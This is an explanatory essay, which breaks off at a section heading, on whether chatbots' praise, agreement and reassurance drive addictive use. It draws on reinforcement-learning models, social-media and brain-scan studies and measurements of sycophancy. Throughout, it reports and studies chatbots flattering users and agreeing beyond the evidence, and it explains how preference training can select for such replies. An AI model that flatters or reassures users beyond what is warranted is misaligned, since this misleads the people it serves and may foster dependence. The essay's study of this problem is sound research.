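# Praise, Empathy and Reassurance from Chatbots as a Cause of Addictive Use

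## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI often reply warmly to personal messages. They compliment the user, take the user's side, sympathise and reassure. Some researchers, and some users describing their own experience, believe this warmth helps make chatbots addictive. In their view, a kind reply acts as a reward that brings the user back, and some people lose control over how often they return.

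In an ordinary case, a woman pastes a draft email into a chatbot one evening. The email asks her manager for a week off, and she adds that she is afraid of looking lazy. The chatbot replies that anyone would be nervous after such a busy month, that one request for leave is very unlikely to count against her, that she is right to ask, and that the email is beautifully written. She feels better, gives the reply a thumbs-up and sends the email. The next evening she returns with a text to her sister.

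In the supposed loop, the worry prompts her to open the chatbot, and the reply adds something pleasant (the compliment) and removes something unpleasant (the fear). Psychologists call either change reinforcement if it makes her more likely to open the chatbot again. Her return the next evening completes the loop. The thumbs-up belongs to a second loop, because the developer may use such signals to make later versions of the model reply in the same way. She may instead have come back because the chatbot is good with emails, so any test of the claim has to separate the effect of kind replies from that of useful ones.

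M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia made an early version of the argument in 2025. They inspected the interfaces of eight popular chatbots and, as Iyer (2025) recounts in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, identified four features that might contribute to addiction: empathetic and agreeable replies, unpredictable replies, text that appears word by word, and notifications. In a follow-up, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own use as addictive. One user with low self-esteem had got "hooked on the false sense of validation and love" (the researchers paraphrased all quotations for privacy).

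Accounts like that one show that some people experience their use this way. They don't show how many people do, since the researchers went looking for posts about addiction, or that validation was the cause. Even among these posts, Shen and colleagues counted only 13 cases involving agreeableness, which they listed among the design features behind attachment to a chatbot companion, while 125 cases centred on immersion in fictional role play.

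### Four kinds of response, and sycophancy

The reply to the email contained four different things, which everyday talk tends to lump together as "validation". Each can occur alone.

| Kind of response | Definition | A reply with this and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | A positive evaluation of the user's qualities, effort or work | "This is a clear, well-organised email." |
| Agreement | Endorsement of the user's opinion or action | "Yes, ask for the week off." |
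| Empathic response | An expression of understanding of, or care for, what the user feels | "It sounds as though this has been weighing on you." |
| Reassurance | A statement to an anxious user that the feared thing is unlikely, or that they are all right | "One request for leave is very unlikely to count against you." |

A chatbot can praise a user's writing and still disagree with the user, as in "Beautifully written, but don't send it." Reassurance differs from empathy because it includes a prediction, which can turn out to be wrong.

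Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguish praise from similar responses in much the same way. "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges an emotion, while "That is a brilliant insight" evaluates the user's thinking. They also tested whether an existing measure of flattery, built around validation and indirectness, could identify replies that human annotators had marked as excessive in their praise. Given one excessive reply and one acceptable reply, it would rank the pair correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure designed for praise would be correct 92% of the time. A study that measures only validation will therefore miss a good deal of praise.

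Sycophancy is praise or agreement beyond what the user's contribution or conduct warrants. The wording of a reply does not settle whether it is sycophantic, because the same compliment can be fair to one person and absurd to another. Vennemeyer and colleagues put this into a formula, which in simplified form reads:

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

Here P is the total strength of the praise in a reply, W is the amount the situation warrants, and X is the excess. W rises with the gap between the quality of what the user said and what one would expect from that user. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum has done better than expected, so "Great job" is warranted. When an engineer solves one, the gap is close to zero, so "Great work!" is excessive.

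Someone still has to judge what is warranted, and people disagree. When the researchers asked two veteran schoolteachers to label excessive praise, the teachers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45 on average). Every published rate of sycophancy depends on a judgment of this kind.

Agreement should be judged by whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, based only on the user's account. The woman's chatbot likewise had no information about her manager except what she had typed.

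A reply does not have to be sycophantic to be rewarding. Deserved praise is also pleasant, perhaps more so than undeserved praise, and accurate reassurance relieves fear at least as well as false reassurance. A developer could therefore remove all sycophancy from a chatbot and leave much of the supposed reward in place. Excessive praise and reassurance matter to the argument mainly because they make the rewards more frequent. For example, a person whose drafts deserve a compliment once a month can get one every night from a chatbot that praises too readily.

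### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Chatbots give these responses often, and beyond what is warranted.
2. Users experience the responses as pleasure or relief.
3. That experience makes users return.
4. In some users wanting (the drive to seek the experience) outlasts liking (the pleasure it gives), and use becomes uncontrolled and harmful.
5. Developers select models for what users approve of and return to, which strengthens the responses.

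If chatbots hand out these responses freely, the responses feel good and the feeling brings people back, the result is a habit, and plenty of habits are harmless. Addiction also involves loss of control and harm, and this is where critics of the idea object. Shen and colleagues report that these critics see too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or stop functioning normally. The premise about developers explains how the risk could grow over time. A person could become addicted to a chatbot that nobody ever updated, but if developers keep selecting for approval, each new model may be harder to stop using than the last.

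In tests, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key to show that the user's contribution was ordinary.

Anthropic instead sampled real conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal guidance, and an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those, and in 25% of those about relationships. Developers have since released newer models, and the classifier scored praise, agreement and frankness together, so the two sets of figures do not measure the same thing. Both still suggest that sycophancy is more common in conversations about the personal, open-ended subjects that people bring to a chatbot when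 they want comfort.

The premise about developers depends on how they make chatbots. A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes, is a large mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. To produce a reply, the program picks one of these, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant.

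Preference training comes afterwards and makes the model more likely to give the kinds of responses that people rate highly or choose over others. In a common form, the model generates two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which reply people would pick, then adjust the language model so that replies the second model scores highly become more probable. For example, the people choosing might see two replies to the woman's email, one calling it beautifully written and the other pointing out that its second paragraph repeats the first. If they tend to pick the compliment, the model becomes more likely to give compliments in other conversations too, even though nobody intended this.

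Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use them over long periods. A reply that pleases users at first may not be one they would choose after a month.

Developers can also use the same kind of training to reduce sycophancy, so its effect depends a good deal on who grades the replies and what they reward. To make relationship advice less sycophantic, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well they followed the company's written principles. In difficult test conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, although the company could not say how much of the drop came from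 this training.

### How many people turn to chatbots for comfort or company

Recent estimates range from 4% of adults to a third, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. A chart from the same survey, Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 42% of adults had used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The share getting emotional support was higher among adults under 30, at one in five, according to another Pew chart from the survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

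The British figure looks far higher. Kirk and colleagues asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 33% had. But the question combined three uses, and people counted even if they had done so only once. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) went to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and 5% to products designed for companionship, so a study confined to companion apps would miss most of them. Such use appears to be rising, judging by the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

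The number of people counted as AI companion users depends heavily on how the term is defined. *The Rise of AI Companions* (May 2026), an American survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its definition included anyone who had used a language model for amusement, and 66% of the group had used one to entertain themselves. Only 20% of the group had turned to one when feeling lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

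The numbers are larger among young people, however they are interpreted. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier on average. Gallup could not tell whether they turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, whether using it had affected their social lives, or whether something else caused both.

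In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users send messages that show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which Gizmodo calculated to be 1.2 million people. This estimate comes closer to measuring attachment than use alone, but it does not count people who are addicted.

### Use that is not addiction

A chatbot can be pleasant without being addictive. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after a conversation, yet 36% would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all, and only 24% would miss it a lot. A person can also form a habit without having a disorder. The habit may just be opening the same app at the same hour.

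Emotional dependence goes further. It means relying on the chatbot for comfort or company, which can still be a reasonable response to circumstances. One person in the survey, isolated by poor health, relied on AI to meet social needs. That may or may not be good for the person, but reliance alone does not show a loss of control.

Some evidence is hard to place in these categories. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, monitored a Reddit community for Character.AI users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a jump in negative posts whenever the service went down, and some posters described symptoms of withdrawal. But people also complain when their email stops working, and a post written during an outage cannot show how the writer's use affects the rest of their life.

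Researchers have not agreed on a definition of chatbot addiction, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, but most definitions require harm as well as heavy reliance. Behavioural addiction of any kind means persistently impaired control over an activity that the person continues despite significant harm. The woman with the email could consult her chatbot every night for a year, feel better each time and miss it badly on holiday without being addicted in this sense. She would be addicted if she kept trying and failing to cut down while her work, sleep or friendships seriously suffered.

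## How rewards make a behaviour more likely

Psychologists have studied for about a century how the consequences of an action affect whether a person or animal repeats it, and the argument about chatbots draws heavily on that work. They say a consequence reinforces an action only if it makes the action more likely, so enjoying the consequence is not enough. If the woman with the email enjoyed the compliment on her writing but would have opened the chatbot just as often without it, the compliment did not reinforce her use of the chatbot.

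If the reply does bring her back, the compliment is positive reinforcement and the relief from fear is negative reinforcement. People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, but punishment makes a behaviour less likely. When a painkiller relieves someone's headache, the relief is negative reinforcement, and they will probably take the same painkiller next time.

Rewards act most strongly on whatever the person did just before. With a chatbot, that is sending a message, perhaps of a particular type, such as one that confides a worry. If kind replies reinforce anything, the first effect should be more messages of that type in the same conversation. Opening the app the next evening is a further step, which the user takes because they have learned that it leads to such replies. A study that counts only messages within a conversation therefore does not show whether people come back.

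### Learning from prediction errors

A simple rule describes how repeated rewards change what someone expects. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a version of it in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals, and researchers still build on it. Let V be the value the woman has learned to expect from a session with the chatbot, and r the reward she actually gets. The prediction error is the difference:

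$$\delta = r - V$$

After each session she moves her expectation some fraction of the way towards what happened:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta$$

The fraction α, called the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. With a high rate, the last few sessions largely determine what she expects.

In an example with invented numbers, the chatbot praises her in every session, the praise is worth 1 each time, α is 0.2, and she starts out expecting nothing. In the first session the error is 1 and V rises to 0.2. In the second the error is 0.8 and V rises to 0.36. After n sessions V equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

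| Sessions so far | Learned value (V) | Next prediction error | Chance of opening the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 88% |

After ten sessions the praise hardly surprises her, but she values a session almost as highly as she ever will. She could truthfully report that the compliments no longer make much impression and still open the app as often as before. (Whether she also enjoys them less is a separate matter, which depends on the difference between liking and wanting.)

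The last column requires a second rule, one that turns value into action. Researchers often use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability:

$$P(\text{open}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V - c)}}$$

Here c is the value of whatever else she might do with the time, such as phoning her sister, and β sets how strongly the difference between V and c affects her choice. The table uses c = 0.5 and β = 4. When V equals c, the chance is 50%. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards both ends, so a little extra praise changes the chance most for someone who is undecided.

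The alternatives also matter. If her sister goes abroad and c drops to 0.2, her chance of opening the app after ten sessions rises from 83% to 94%, even though the chatbot's replies are no warmer. An isolated person could therefore use a chatbot far more than a sociable person who finds it equally rewarding.

These equations apply to any reward. A compliment, a correct answer to a tax question and relief from anxiety all contribute to r. A rising V indicates that she finds the sessions rewarding, but we can't tell from V how much of the reward comes from praise.

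### Constant and unpredictable praise

Now suppose a different chatbot praises her at random in half of her sessions. A session with praise is worth 2 and one without is worth 0, so the average is still 1. Her learned value, V, again climbs towards 1, but then keeps fluctuating around it. When V is 1, a compliment produces an error of +1 and raises V to 1.2. If the next evening's session has no praise, the error is −1.2 and V drops to 0.96. However long she continues, the errors average 1 in size, whereas under constant praise they shrink towards zero.

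The size of the errors matters because it affects the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Certain dopamine-releasing cells fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less than usual when it is worse. An unpredictable reward can therefore keep triggering bursts of dopamine long after a predictable one has stopped. Most comparisons between apps and slot machines start from this finding.

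But large errors alone don't bring her back more often. Under the simple rule, the good and bad surprises cancel out, so V averages 1 with either chatbot. With the numbers above, she would be slightly less likely to open the unpredictable one, because at that point on the curve a fall in V lowers her chance of opening the app more than an equal rise increases it. Anyone who argues that unpredictability makes chatbots compelling needs a further assumption, such as that people find the uncertainty itself exciting.

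Animal experiments offer some support. A reward schedule is the rule for which actions earn a reward. On a continuous schedule, every press of a lever delivers food. On a variable-ratio schedule, food arrives after a changing number of presses, perhaps ten on average, and animals press fast with few pauses, since any press might deliver food. Slot machines pay out in roughly this way. On an interval schedule, a press delivers food only after some time has passed, so rapid pressing gains little.

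Schedules also affect how long a behaviour continues after the rewards stop. Animals and people rewarded only some of the time generally persist longer than those rewarded every time, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation is that the change is harder to notice. If a chatbot has praised the woman in every session for a month, she can tell that something has changed after one session without praise. If it praised her in half of them, she would need about five sessions without praise in a row to suspect a change, since that would happen by chance only 3% of the time. Another explanation is that she has learned to persist because a compliment eventually followed earlier runs of plain replies.

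The simple learning rule does not explain this effect. Under the rule, V falls by a fifth after each unrewarded session, whatever the earlier schedule, and reaches about 0.11 after ten such sessions in both cases. To explain the extra persistence, a model must also represent the person's beliefs about how rewards arrive.

### The slot-machine comparison

Shen and Yoon were among the first to apply these ideas to chatbots in detail. The eight products they inspected were Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. As Iyer summarises their paper, they drew on existing research into how addictions work to propose a route to addiction for each of their four features:

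- Responses are unpredictable, so a user may be delighted with one and disappointed by the next. Shen and Yoon compare this uncertainty to a slot machine's and suggest that it increases dopamine release.
- Text appears gradually. Five of the eight products displayed replies word by word and two used a fade-in. The movement may act as a cue that a reward is coming, like the graphics on a slot machine.
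- Some companion products, including Character.AI, start conversations and notify the user by email. The user may take this as a sign that the chatbot cares and wants to talk.
- Responses are empathic and agreeable. ChatGPT often agreed with users whether or not they were right, and Replika used language that makes people feel heard.

Shen and Yoon did not measure dopamine or compare users who saw a feature with users who did not. Their paper gives good reasons to test each pattern, but it does not estimate how much any of them contributes to addictive use.

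In a review of possible mechanisms in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also compare chatbots' personalised and "often unpredictable" responses to variable-ratio reinforcement. But elsewhere they attribute emotional dependence to the "immediacy and predictability" of the feedback. Both could be true, since a chatbot reliably answers within seconds but less reliably gives a good answer. However, if predictable and unpredictable feedback both count as causes of addiction, almost any chatbot would fit the theory.

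The slot-machine comparison fits chatbot praise poorly. Most plays on a slot machine lose, and the player cannot influence the result. A chatbot user bets nothing on each message, can reword a request that went badly, and can ask for encouragement. If the chatbot praises nearly every message, the reward schedule is close to continuous. Prediction errors should then fade within a couple of weeks of daily use, and the user should notice quickly if the praise stops.

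How consistently a chatbot praises its users depends on the model and the subject. At the rates that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, excessive praise alone would be an intermittent reward, but deserved compliments, agreement and sympathy would make rewards more frequent. A user who talks mostly about personal matters will receive more warmth than one who asks about chemistry, so the same chatbot could reward two people on quite different schedules.

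Defenders of the comparison can reply that the quality of the answers varies even when the praise does not. Chatbots pick words partly at random, so the same message can get an insightful reply one day and a bland one the next. A compliment on exactly what the user was proud of is also more rewarding than a generic one.

This point is reasonable, but it is partly about something other than praise. If praise adds a steady 0.5 to every session, and the usefulness of the answer adds either 1 or 0 with equal chance, the average is 1 again. Once V has settled, prediction errors average 0.5 in size, and all of them come from the usefulness of the answers. The unpredictability would then help to explain why people keep asking chatbots questions, and the praise would be a constant bonus. Praise would be an unpredictable reward only if the praise itself varied, for example in how well it fits the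 person.

Users' own accounts also suggest that chatbots are unlike slot machines. In the Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues analysed, people linked their dependence to getting exactly what they wanted with very little effort, which is why the researchers called it the "AI Genie" phenomenon. Getting what one wants every time is closer to a continuous schedule than to a gamble. Reliable rewards can support frequent use, as the table of learned values illustrates. For example, people make coffee every morning knowing it will contain caffeine.

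### Approval and the timing of social media posts

The best behavioural evidence that approval works as a reward comes from social media, where researchers can count both the approval and the behaviour that follows. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three specialist sites, two about fashion and one about gardening (*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, 2021). They treated posting for likes like an animal pressing a lever for food.

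Their model concerns how long people wait between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without likes in the meantime, and that costs more when likes are plentiful. In a simple version of this trade-off, the total cost of a gap of length τ is

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where C reflects how much the effort bothers the person and R̄ is the average rate of reward. The cost is lowest when τ equals the square root of C/R̄. Doubling the rate of likes would therefore shorten the ideal gap by about 29%. In the full model, people learn R̄ from prediction errors and adjust their timing as they go.

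This model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gaps between their posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter than when it was low. On the other sites, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter.

Such data can mislead, because someone having an exciting month may post more and also attract more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The researchers controlled the likes, which supposedly came from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, so the approval itself had some effect on how often they posted. The effect was modest and measured over a very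 short period, and the researchers point out that their data do not show whether heavy use is addictive.

This model depends on the average rate of reward. A chatbot that reliably praises its users would give them a high rate, so they should return sooner, even if the praise never surprised them. The argument that praise brings people back therefore doesn't require the praise to be unpredictable, as a slot machine's payouts are.

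More recent work suggests that reward is only part of the explanation. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera et al., 2026) compared seven models of the posting patterns of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models fitted better than Lindström's and combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep to one's recent pace regardless of likes. People posted again sooner after receiving more likes than usual. But the most frequent posters relied more on habit, and seemed less likely to change their behaviour when a post received fewer likes than expected.

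If chatbot use works similarly, praise may matter a good deal at first and less once opening the chatbot has become automatic. If a developer toned down the praise, the heaviest users might then change their behaviour the least. Turner and colleagues also found no relationship between well-being and either habit or reward learning, so neither is in itself a sign of harm.

These results apply only partly to chatbots. Likes come from other people, who can see the post and may think better of its author, whereas a chatbot's compliment is private and doesn't improve the user's reputation. A chatbot also replies in seconds, while likes accumulate over hours. Researchers could fit the same kind of model to chat logs to test whether praise shortens the time until the next visit.

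### What brain scans add

*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008) compared the brain's response to approval with its response to money. The researchers scanned 19 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The participants received money in one experiment and learned in another that people had a good impression of them. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in reward.

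*Praise = money?* (2008), the National Institute for Physiological Sciences' press release about the study, presented this as support for the theory that people act kindly to earn approval much as they work for a salary. The overlap suggests that the brain treats a good reputation as rewarding, but it does not show that praise and money are equally powerful, or that the participants would have made any effort to get more praise. Each point in an fMRI image also averages over a huge number of cells, so two rewards can show activity at the same point while involving different cells.

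Later studies connect these responses to online behaviour. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity*, a 2025 review, lists the striatum and the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine, among the brain areas that respond when people receive a like. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, a 2013 brain-scanning study, participants saw words that they believed others had used to describe them. People whose nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, responded more to their own gains in reputation than to other people's tended to use social media more. Sensitivity to approval might lead to heavier use, but heavy use might also increase that sensitivity.

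One experiment bears on whether constant praise loses some of its effect. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) had students in a scanner search for a letter T among Ls. After each correct answer, one cartoon face said "Excellent! Nice" if the student had been fast and "Excellent! But slow" if not. A second face said "Excellent! Nice" regardless of speed, and a third showed only a row of Xs.

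In the 31 students analysed, the right nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to the face whose feedback tracked their performance than to the one that always gave the same praise. The students also said that the performance-based feedback made them happier. This is roughly what one would expect if predictable praise produces smaller prediction errors. However, neither kind of praise differed clearly from the row of Xs in that region, and the faces appeared in random order, so even the unvarying praise was not fully predictable. The students may simply have valued feedback that reflected how they were doing.

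On average, the students were happier with unconditional praise than with the Xs, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking praise tended to favour the flattering face more. Fujiwara and colleagues did not find that any of the praise made students faster or more accurate, so the experiment is evidence about how praise feels and how the brain responds to it, not about whether it reinforces behaviour.

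No published study appears to have measured dopamine in people while they used a chatbot. Claims that a chatbot's compliments release dopamine are inferences from gambling, social media and other activities. Ordinary fMRI cannot show whether they are true, because it measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine. To detect dopamine release in healthy people, researchers usually need a PET scan, in which they inject a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors.

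Some researchers have scanned people who were using chatbots or thinking about them, but for other purposes. PsyPost's *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* describes an experiment in which 93 students studied the cardiovascular system with a chatbot. The researchers wanted to know how feedback that prompted reflection or offered emotional support affected learning. *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings for AI* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 42 women recalled memories of a virtual character and of their own boyfriends. Responsive characters increased activity in regions that Hedrih associates with high-level thinking, emotion regulation and social understanding, but this is not evidence about reward.

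The brain may also respond less to machines than to people. Lab Manager's *Speaking with a Robot Is Not as Pleasant* reports a 2019 fMRI study in which talking with a human activated the brain's social reward system more than talking with a robot did. That robot predates modern chatbots, which converse far more fluently.

Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, tested a situation closer to that of a chatbot evaluating its user. Each of their 40 participants first had a recorded conversation with a stranger. Later, the participants saw a series of adjectives while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. After each adjective, a coloured circle supposedly showed whether an evaluation of them was positive, neutral or negative. They believed that the evaluations came from the stranger, from ChatGPT or from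 a new AI capable of consciousness. The feedback was actually random, so only its supposed source differed.

A brain response linked to evaluating and absorbing information was weaker when participants believed the feedback came from either AI than when they believed it came from the stranger. Positive feedback produced a larger response than neutral or negative feedback, and Peters and colleagues found no sign that this difference depended on the source. Participants also rated the feedback as equally pleasant whichever source they thought it came from. Approval from a machine may therefore hold less of a person's attention without losing its appeal. However, the coloured circles in this study are very different from a chatbot that remembers personal details and asks about the user's life.

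## Praise and agreement

Praise and agreement can keep people coming back to chatbots only if chatbots supply plenty of both, and they do. How much of this praise and agreement users deserve depends on the standard used. For praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues define the standard with an explicit calculation called SyPr, short for sycophantic praise.

### How SyPr measures excess praise

The first step is to add up the praise in a reply. A language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence and labels each compliment as being about the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It also rates the strength of each compliment on a seven-point scale, and the researchers convert the rating to a number between 0 and 1. "Yes, that's correct" counts as the weakest sort of praise. The total for each type is the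 observed praise, P.

The second step estimates how much praise the user has earned. V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality one would expect from that kind of user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a chemistry question, V is 1 if the user's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a moral argument, V comes from a marking scheme. To set E, GPT-5.4 estimated how well a given kind of person, such as a teacher or an engineer, would score on the same test. The gap between the two, Δ = V − E, determines the warranted praise:

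$$W = \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-(b + k\Delta)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that converted the value of a session into a chance of opening the app. The ceiling, α, limits how much praise even a superb contribution can warrant. Two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies was excessive, and they chose the parameter values that best reproduced those judgments, which were about 3.2 for α, −1.3 for b and 4.2 for k.

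In the third step, the amount of each type of praise above W counts as excess. The final score is a weighted sum of the three excesses.

Suppose the email asking for a week off has a quality of 0.6. The chatbot compliments the email twice, with a combined strength of 1.5. It also praises the writer's care (0.6) and says the writer has a real talent for words (0.9). The table uses the fitted values above and, for simplicity, a weight of 0.25 for each type of praise.

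| Who wrote the email | Expected quality (E) | Gap (Δ) | Warranted praise of each type (W) | Excess about the email | Excess about the care | Excess about the talent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional speechwriter | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| An office worker | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A ten-year-old | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

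All three rows have the same email and reply, and differ only in the expectations. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained the measure to score excessive replies above 0.05, so the reply would count as sycophantic in the first two rows but not in the third.

The formula gives each type of praise its own allowance, so a chatbot that spreads its compliments evenly over the person, the process and the outcome can give three times as much praise before it scores anything as one that gives only one type. Praise also accumulates over sentences, so a long, mildly complimentary reply can score higher than a short, gushing one. People may not judge flattery in either of these ways, although SyPr matched human judgments better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

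### How often chatbots overpraise

For the tests, Vennemeyer and colleagues invented users with different levels of ability. Some users answered questions in mathematics, chemistry or economics, while others offered a moral argument or presented a meaningless sentence as profound.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Share of praising replies that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
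| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 81.8% | 29.0% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 37% |

All four models therefore usually gave some kind of praise, and most of it was not excessive. If praise is a reward, users get most of it for contributions that deserve praise, or at least deserve to be called correct.

Rates varied far more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 1.3% on economics. GPT-5.4 (53.9%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (67.7%) also had high rates on moral reasoning. Meaningless sentences also drew praise. When an invented teacher offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

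The human judgments confirm this pattern but not the ranking of the models. The researchers who read GPT-5.4's replies found excessive praise in none of those about economics and in 49.6% of those about moral reasoning. But they judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse than GPT-5.4 overall (18.6% against 17.0%), whereas the automatic measure rated it slightly better. On moral reasoning, they found excessive praise in 29.6% of Claude's replies, well below the 41.9% from SyPr. The difference between the two models is too small for the measure to show which is better.

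Another result is more directly relevant to the theory of reward. Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the test conversations into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. From the lowest group to the highest, the average praise that GPT-5.4's users deserved rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12 (adding the three types together), but the praise they received rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. On this scale, GPT-5.4 overpraised poor work and underpraised excellent work, and the other three models behaved similarly.

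A chatbot like this compliments its users fairly steadily and mostly regardless of what they do, which is closer to a continuous schedule of reward than to a slot machine's. If Fujiwara's experiment is a guide, such praise may also please people less than praise they have earned.

Users can also get more praise by asking for the chatbot's opinion. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the end of the user's message, the rate of excessive praise rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the user's contribution was the same.

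These rates come from brief exchanges with invented users. Real users return to the same subjects, argue, and tell the chatbot about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that praise may change over a longer relationship.

### What psychologists know about praise

Most research on praise concerns children. Jennifer Henderlong and Mark Lepper reviewed it in 2002 and, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues, concluded that praise can be good or bad, depending on whether it seems sincere, what it gives the person credit for, whether it feels controlling, what standard it implies, and the culture.

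Sincerity and standards matter most for chatbots. People benefit from praise they believe they have earned, and tend to take inflated praise for flattery. Praise for something easy can also seem patronising, because it suggests that the speaker expected very little. A chatbot's steady compliments may still keep their effect, because it is difficult for users to notice from their own conversations that the praise is indiscriminate. The woman with the email sees that the chatbot praised her draft, but not that it praised thousands of others that evening.

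Psychologists also distinguish praise by its target, and SyPr takes its three types from this research. In 1999, Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck linked praise of the person to contingent self-worth, which means feeling valuable only while succeeding or receiving approval. Praise of the process, such as effort or strategy, is associated with greater persistence. But a 2018 study by Rachael Reavis and colleagues found that calling an adult a "hard worker" had bad effects after the person failed, apparently because the phrase describes the kind of person they are, even though it mentions effort.

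Praise could plausibly lead to compulsive use by making people's self-worth contingent on approval. Someone whose self-respect depends on the latest compliment will soon need another, and a chatbot can always provide one. However, all four models mostly praised outcomes, describing ordinary arguments as unusually nuanced or insightful, and seldom told users that they were clever. It is unknown whether hearing for a year that one's ideas are insightful has the same effect as hearing that one is brilliant.

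A larger problem with applying this research to chatbots is that psychologists use "persistence" to mean that a child keeps working at the puzzle or the sums. They do not usually measure whether the child goes back to the adult who gave the praise, which is the behavior that matters for the argument about addiction.

### Flattery from a computer

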